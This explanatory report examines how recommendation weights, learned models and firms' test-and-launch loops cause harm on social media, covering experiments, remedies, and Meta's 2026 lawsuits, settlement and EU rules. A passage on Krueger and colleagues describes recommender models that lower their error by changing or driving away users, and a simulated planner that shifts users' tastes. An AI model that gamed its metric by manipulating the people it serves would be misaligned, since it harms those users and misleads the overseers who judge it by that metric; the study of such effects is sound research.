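Changing the weights alone adds 2 points of harm, and changing the model alone adds 1. Changing both adds 10, so 7 of the 10 points appear only when the firm makes both changes. A firm that tested each change separately and added the results would expect a harm score of 13.

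The Shapley value, a standard method in economics, can still divide the total by averaging each change's effect over the possible orders. If the weights change first, they add 2 points and the model then adds 8. If the model changes first, it adds 1 and the weights then add 9. The average is 5.5 points for the weights and 4.5 for the model.

These shares depend on a convention of splitting the 7 joint points evenly, and they are a poor guide to how much harm a fix would remove. If a firm has made both changes and has a harm score of 20, restoring the old weights lowers the score to 11, while restoring the crude model lowers it to 12. Either step removes most of the added harm, and restoring the old weights is usually cheaper.

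Averages can mislead in a worse way, as the simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows. They trained the short-sighted program and the planner twice, first on engagement alone and then with extra credit for posts that would also have suited users' starting tastes and the tastes users would have developed from random recommendations. The table gives the sum of the three measures, where higher is better.

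| | Short-sighted program | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain engagement | 9.69 | 6.33 |
| With extra credit | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead lowered the score by 3.4 points under plain engagement and raised it by 3.2 points under the broader objective. The more capable program was better at whatever its designers asked for. Averaging over the two objectives hides this, because the choice of program then has almost no effect (−0.1) and the choice of objective appears to account for everything. The extra credit was part of the score, so training on it was bound to help, but planning ahead did not have to help under one objective and hurt under the other. Given this reversal, firms in this simulation should want less capable models only if they intend to keep optimizing for plain engagement.

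### What the real experiments changed

None of the experiments on real users described so far included all four groups. Most changed the weights and the model together, or changed neither.

The best-known experiments, from the 2020 US election, include a three-month test of a chronological feed, which raised the share of political posts. Such a feed uses no predictions or weights, so the test compares the whole ranking system with having none. It can't show whether different weights on the same model would have shown people more political posts, although the opposite result of the 2018 test suggests that the details matter a great deal.

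In another experiment, on Facebook, reshares spread political news but did not detectably change beliefs or opinions. Removing reshares changes which posts are available to rank but not the formula or the model, so the experiment tested one feature of Facebook's design. The result is rather reassuring for anyone who feared that a few months of reshares would transform people's politics. Like the chronological feed experiment, it could not capture how publishers and parties adapt to the ordinary ranking.

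The ranked feed may also have been unusual during these experiments. If the comparison group's feed included Facebook's emergency measures of that autumn, such as the extra weight on the quality of publishers' journalism, the experiments measured the effect of replacing a ranking that favored high-quality news more than usual. The results would then be weaker evidence about the ranking Facebook used in ordinary months.

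The table sets out what each study varied.

| Study | What changed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Angry reaction cut to zero, 2020 | A ranking weight | Less misinformation |
| Chronological feed, 2020 | Weights and model, both removed | More political posts |
| Reshares removed, 2020 | The posts available | Less political news, no detectable change in beliefs |
| Facebook deactivated, 2018 | The whole service | Less polarization on issues |
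| YouTube's new model design, 2019 | The model | More time watching recommended videos |
| Carroll and colleagues, simulated | The objective and the learning method | The better learner did worse or better, depending on the objective |

Firms test new models on live users all the time, but when they publish the results, as in the YouTube row, they report engagement. Outsiders almost never see tests of a new model that also measure harm. The public evidence that weights cause harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that models do, partly because Haugen's documents came from the people who argued about weights.

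To run all four groups, a firm would have to interrupt its normal routine by training both models in advance and freezing them. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), Facebook continually monitors its deployed models. Gade, a former manager, said his engineers got notifications every few days when likes or comments were down, and then worked out whether any models needed retraining. If a new set of weights lowered comments, it could trigger retraining, and the test would then measure the effects of both the new weights and the retrained model.

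It would also need more users, because estimating whether two changes reinforce each other means comparing two differences, which doubles the number of users needed in each group for an effect of a given size. If about 10% of users report a bad experience each week, detecting one extra percentage point from the combination takes about 29,000 survey answers in each of the four groups. Large services have surveyed more people than that to answer less important questions.

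### When the selection loop trains the model

The test assumes that one can distinguish the model from the process that selects it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show how the two can become hard to separate. In their example, a firm judges a system by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can do better by predicting its users better or by changing them so they are easier to predict.

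A model could raise its average accuracy just by driving people away. Say it predicts the clicks of moderate users correctly 60% of the time and those of extreme users 80% of the time, and the service has equal numbers of each. Its average accuracy is 70%. If half the moderates leave, the average rises to about 73%, although its predictions for either group haven't improved.

Ordinary training does not usually find this shortcut, because it only reduces the error on the current example. Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of adding an outer loop. They used population-based training, in which several models train side by side. At regular intervals, the program copies the best fifth over the worst fifth and slightly alters the settings.

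In one of their tests, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is always zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will not vary at all in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error a round later, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25. Training on present error alone never teaches the model to do this, because predicting zero always gives a lower expected error in the current round. The outer loop favors this behavior, even though the performance metric is the same, because it compares models by their error at the end of an interval, and those that happened to behave this way have lower error by then.

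They got a similar result with a simulated news service. Recommenders trained with the outer loop caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests and, at the same level of performance, larger changes in who used the service. As in the other simulations, they had made it possible for users to change, so the finding is about what the outer loop adds.

Product development resembles the simulation. A social media firm trains several versions of a short-sighted model, gives each to a group of users for a few weeks, and launches the version with the best numbers. If one version has by luck made its users a little more compulsive, it has an advantage in the comparison. If it wins, the firm copies it to everyone and starts again from there. Compulsion can spread this way without any engineer asking for it or any model planning it. The same mechanism causes the drift in lost sleep, except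 that here it acts on the parameters inside the model. The comparison is limited because commercial launches are far less frequent than the copying steps in the simulation, and staff can refuse them.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moved each model to a different copy of the environment at every step so that no model benefited from the changes it had caused. A firm could imitate this by reassigning users to new versions every day. Google's advertising researchers did something similar for another purpose, showing changed ads to a fresh sample of cookies each day. Swapping fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the simulated news service. It would also hide benefits that take months to appear, such as Facebook's gain from sending fewer notifications.

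Some systems have no separate weights to hold fixed. LinkedIn's program adjusted its weights every hour from members' behaviour. Narayanan mentions contextual bandits, programs that automate some of the work of A/B testing and adjust the system as results come in. YouTube's 2024 system learns how to combine its predictions, and OpenAI used its thumbs-up signal directly in training ChatGPT. For these systems, the useful experiment is to vary the objective and the learning method, as Carroll and colleagues did in simulation. People choose both, so the firm's choices are still part of the explanation even when the system is purely automatic, but the firm makes them earlier, before anyone has seen what they lead to.

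### Cause and responsibility

Haugen told the senators that companies have "a hundred percent control over their algorithms". Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. Both can be right, because Facebook can give comments any weight it likes and still be unable to foresee how a billion people and thousands of publishers will respond.

Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, so in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight of a comment high. Narayanan thinks this may have backfired by helping posts written to start arguments, though the leaked documents are inconclusive. If he is right, the firm's choice caused harm that its staff were trying to prevent.

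A causal share, such as the 5.5 points in the example, therefore does not measure blame. People usually hold someone responsible for a harm to the extent that the person could have foreseen it and had another option. By that standard, Facebook's responsibility for its comment and reshare weights grew over time, even if the weights did the same damage per post throughout. In January 2018 its staff could believe they were making the feed healthier. By that November a researcher had asked in writing whether Facebook rewarded outrage. By April 2020 Zuckerberg had received a proposal to remove downstream MSI.

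Haugen testified that she and the reporter Jeff Horwitz had read a hundred pages on how downstream MSI spread hate speech and misinformation, and could not understand why anyone would keep it. Their best theory was that employees' bonuses depended on MSI. She stressed that this was only their interpretation.

A firm can also be responsible for not deciding. Narayanan describes two principles that guided Facebook's engineers: stay neutral between kinds of content unless a post breaks the rules or comes close, and assume the algorithm knows best what users want. Together they let staff avoid taking any view on what the feed should contain. Even when Facebook demoted posts that were "bad for the world", it took the definition from a survey of users. There are decent reasons for this restraint, since many people would dislike a Facebook with firm opinions about which politics should thrive. But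 when a harmful pattern emerges, everyone at the firm can truthfully say they never chose it.

The same distinction applies to users. Someone who writes an insult is responsible for writing it, and Facebook is responsible for showing it to 10,000 people. A 14-year-old who lingers on a diet video helps cause the next fifty diet videos, which would not have appeared otherwise, but few people would hold her responsible for them.

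Haugen wanted to change Section 230, the American legal provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. It would still cover the posts but no longer cover the firm's decisions about ranking them. She reasoned that companies have less control over what users write. A court applying such a rule would often face harm that required both the post and the ranking, and could ask whether the harm would have happened without the post and whether it would have happened without the ranking. In the invented example, removing either the new weights or the learned model eliminates most of the added harm. This overlap hardly matters to liability when the same firm is responsible for both causes, but it matters more when different parties are responsible, as when a publisher writes an angry headline because angry headlines rank higher.

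## Changing the metrics, the tests and the launch rules

Liability makes a firm pay for past harm. Preventing further harm requires changing how the firm picks the next version of its feed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can "maximize" something at four different levels, each with its own measures and time scale. The last column of the table adds the remedies that act at each level.

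| Level | Typical measures | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Survey predictions, lower weights on comments |
| Launch decision, after one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality | Harm guardrails, vetoes |
| Team goal, over 6 to 12 months | Difference from a holdout group | Harm measured in the holdout |
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue, prevalence of rule-breaking posts | New targets, limits set by law |

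A remedy at one level can fail if the other levels stay the same. Suppose engineers add a quality signal to the ranking formula while their team's goal is still to increase comments. Changes that weaken the signal will tend to raise comments in A/B tests, so the team will gradually remove the signal by launching the changes that win.

### Surveys and quality signals in place of engagement

Engagement is not a safe target because people sometimes do things they would not choose on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. The platform wants to serve these users but can observe only what they do. In this model, some changes that raise engagement make users happier while others make them worse off, and engagement can rise steadily until people abruptly quit.

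A simpler calculation than theirs shows the difficulty. After each post, a user scrolls on by impulse with probability p, so a session lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) posts on average. Each post is worth v to the user and takes time worth 2 elsewhere, so the session's average net value is (v − 2) ÷ (1 − p).

| Feed | Value per post | Chance of scrolling on | Posts per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
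| A | 3 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.95 | 20 | −10 |

Moving from A to B doubles the posts viewed, and so does moving from B to C. The first move helps the user and the second does harm, but a team that measures success by posts viewed would rate them equally.

One remedy is to rank posts partly by a quality score that is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook had evidence that it needed such a score, since a 2019 internal analysis, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system.

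Somebody has to define quality, and publishers who score badly will call the definition biased. Some platforms avoid part of this problem by looking at who engages with a post. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that drew a politically diverse audience were usually much higher quality than those that drew people of one persuasion. Twitter used the same idea to select the notes that users write to correct misleading posts. Staff then don't have to judge the content, but the method is biased against justified complaints that matter to only one group.

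Another remedy is to ask a small random sample of users about a post, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. The ranking formula then gives this prediction a weight, as it does the prediction that a user will comment. Random sampling matters because a few heavy users produce most likes and comments and can distort those counts on purpose.

These predictions are weak. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation in answers. A weak prediction can still help a feed that picks from thousands of posts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean prediction, and their actual answers average 0.2 × 1.755,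 or about 0.35, standard deviations above the mean answer. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

A firm can word a survey question to get the result it wants. Workshop participants had seen answers differ greatly depending on whether users were asked if a post made them angry or if it would make people angry. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That made the survey useful for justifying a demotion staff already wanted, but weaker as independent evidence of what users thought.

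Facebook also trained a model on complaints, in the form of taps on the X in the corner of a post. Ranking with that model reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10% and raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%. People can also tap the X to bury a rival's posts, so platforms cap such signals or give less weight to users who abuse them.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. A firm can adopt surveys and still give them too little weight to matter, so outsiders would need to know the weight and how it affects the feed.

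Facebook made a blunter change in 2021, when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares in its ranking of political posts. In the invented example with Facebook's 2018 points, the attack on a politician that a friend reshares falls from 1.26 points to 0.06, far below the holiday photo at 0.50. A useful post about a change of polling station would also lose its comment points. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently. Facebook could reverse the 2021 change because it was the company's own policy, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring more political content back into its feeds.

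### Building harm into the tests

In the earlier example of lost sleep, 100 launches added 2.4 points, and a guardrail that blocked only statistically significant harm hardly reduced that total. A firm can do much better with the same survey if it subtracts the measured harm from the engagement gain instead of waiting for a significant result.

To do this, staff express both effects in standard deviations across proposals, and ship a change only if

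engagement effect − 0.3 × harm effect > 0

The 0.3 is the correlation from that example. Subtracting that fraction of the harm leaves a score that is uncorrelated with harm, so the changes that pass don't raise or lower harm on average. If the firm could measure harm perfectly, it would keep √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the engagement gain it would get by ignoring harm. With a survey of 20,000 people per group, the measurement error is three times as large as the typical effect. The rule still stops the drift, but the firm keeps only about 69% of the gain because the noise leads it to reject many good changes.

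A firm that wants to avoid that loss can measure harm better. If it could record lost sleep for every user in a test with a million people per group, it would again keep about 95%. Staff would also need to estimate the correlation from past experiments and repeat the exercise for each kind of harm. The method can't help with harms that a short test misses, such as publishers switching to angrier posts.

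Firms can use long-running holdout groups to measure slow effects on users. They already judge teams by comparison with a holdout, so they would need to add measures of harm to that comparison. If a firm allows lost sleep to rise by at most one point a year above the holdout group's level, surveying about 14,400 people in the holdout and as many outside it is enough to detect a rise of that size.

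If its 100 launches together break the limit, the firm still won't know which ones to undo. It could withhold a different batch of ten from each of ten user groups, but each batch adds only 0.24 points on average, and detecting that takes 250,000 survey answers per group. Facebook could collect that many answers, but a smaller service might have to undo all its launches or launch something that offsets the harm. Holdout users also go without real improvements for months.

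From these results, firms could publish the total change in harm relative to the holdout and the correlation between engagement and harm across all launches. These two figures would be more useful than the results of individual experiments. The public would learn little from a list of 10,000 experiments a year, and a firm that chose which ones to release would choose flattering ones. To prevent selective reporting, firms could register their measures and the publication date in advance, as researchers do for drug trials.

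Requiring a firm to publish its findings on harm gives it a reason to stop measuring harm. Instagram's staff already marked sensitive documents as legally confidential, according to Volichenko, the data scientist who testified in Oakland. A disclosure rule would therefore have to specify the survey that firms must run, as well as require them to publish the results.

### Who can stop a launch

A veto helps if the person who holds it will use it. Volichenko's team never proposed default break reminders for all teenagers because it expected a refusal, and OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's concern must be to block a launch. A credible rule would name who decides and require anyone who overrules them to give reasons in writing. It would also not tie reviewers' pay and promotion to growth.

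A company could afford to review every experiment. At half a day each, one reviewer could examine about 450 a year, so 10,000 experiments would take about 22 people. But the reviewers would see nothing wrong with most experiments, because the harm from a single launch is too small to detect. A veto would do more if it were based on the holdout group, so that all launches of a given kind stopped once their total harm passed a limit. Software engineers use a similar rule for outages. A team that has used up its "error budget" stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

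A government agency could hold the veto instead, as drug regulators do. In the United States, that would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which limits government control of speech, because a feed's ranking determines what people read. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists a related criticism that some of the changes Meta accepted in its 2026 settlement with the states would be unconstitutional if a statute had imposed them.

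### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

American courts have mostly acted after the fact. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in Kaley's case and awarded $6 million. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and enabling child exploitation. A judge later added $567 million to repair the damage, according to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026). In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate data privacy case. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) reports that Meta has said it will appeal both New Mexico judgments.

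UA.News' *Meta spent $9.89 billion on child safety lawsuit settlement* puts Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $64.6 billion. That is about $490,000 a minute, so the Los Angeles award equals about 12 minutes of revenue. But young people and their families have filed more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California's state courts, and awards of that size in all of them would total about $20 billion, divided among the defendants. That gives the companies a strong reason to settle. RTTNews' *Meta Settles With Teen In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, as TikTok and YouTube had done, leaving Snap as the only defendant before opening arguments on 4 November.

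### The August 2026 settlement

On 26 August 2026, eight days into the Oakland trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge signed the agreement the same day, so the court can enforce it.

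Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says teenagers can't turn off the daily limit. Meta must also mute notifications during school hours, interrupt long sessions, hide like counts by default and offer teenagers a non-personalized chronological feed. It has a year to introduce age checks that distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults.

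These terms govern features and hours. Mondaq notes that the engagement-ranked feed remains the default and that Meta does not have to change the algorithm. In the published accounts of the agreement, no term sets a goal metric, restricts an A/B test or changes a ranking weight. The deal does not cover infinite scroll either. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), Bansal and Hendrix quote Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, who said that the settlement relies too much on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving".

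The time limit could still affect which changes win tests. Instagram's internal milestone for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day. If teenagers' use averaged 46 minutes and followed an exponential distribution, about 7% of them would pass two hours on a given day, and the limit would cut teenagers' total minutes by about 7%. A team that counts minutes would gain nothing by keeping those teenagers on the app longer, so features that mainly hold the heaviest users would lose some of their advantage. The team could still gain by increasing a teenager's use from 40 minutes to 80.

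The optional chronological feed will probably reach few teenagers. A 2022 study of Twitter estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. Similarly, according to a 2021 Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, and 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama in September 2026, for at least $100 million, but news reports disagree on whether the deal makes a non-personalized feed the default for teenagers. Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026) lists it as the default, while Legal Reader's *TikTok Agrees to $100m Settlement in Alabama Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* describes it as an option. If Digital Trends is right, Alabama got a much stronger term than the states that settled with Meta.

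A chronological feed also has drawbacks. In the three-month experiment in 2020, it cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% and 20% respectively. The ranked feed it replaced used quality signals as well as engagement. The experiment did not test teenagers' use on school nights, and a feed limited to accounts a teenager has chosen to follow may contain less of the material that worries parents.

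### The auditor and the rivals

An independent auditor will check whether Meta does what it agreed to. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must both approve the auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents and can report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but Meta need not follow the auditor's other recommendations. In principle the auditor could read A/B test results, but only to judge compliance with the listed terms.

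Jeff Allen, research chief of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, though JURIST reports that the auditor will publish summaries. Béjar, the former Instagram consultant, wants somebody independent to measure the harm young people experience, because an auditor can confirm that Meta has installed every feature without learning whether any worked. The settlement also ended the trial in which Volichenko had testified, so the public lost its best current source on Instagram's launch decisions.

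Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The deadline therefore falls in late February 2027, so nobody could judge compliance by the end of 2026. The obligations expire after ten years.

About $5 billion of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent limits and payments, whether by settlement, by law or voluntarily. If they do, Meta must also tighten its daily limit and extend the night block. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This is the best argument for an industry-wide rule, since a firm that gives up engagement on its own may lose users to firms that don't. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, although this would cost it the extra money, which suggests that it either values the limits on its competitors or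 doubts they will agree. AEI cites critics who call the arrangement "regulatory capture via litigation".

Age checks are the other main complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes a clause that has Meta treat new users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age within 14 days, with different protections for people who say they are adults. The group infers that adults with existing accounts may also face teenage limits if they refuse a check (EFF, 2026). Enforcing a limit for minors thus means collecting more information about everybody. Prediction models learn from users' data, and *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the deal leaves in place the data practices behind the harm.

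### Risk assessment in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates more of the selection loop than the American settlement does. Very large services must assess the risks of their design, including their ranking systems, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

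In 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok and Meta over addictive design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations broke the act, and said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service. TikTok could contest the finding before any final decision.

The European approach depends heavily on the firms, which write the risk assessments and choose the auditors. The act does not specify how much extra harm is acceptable for a given gain in engagement. A firm whose tests never measured sleep could complete its assessment without learning that its launches had worsened users' sleep.
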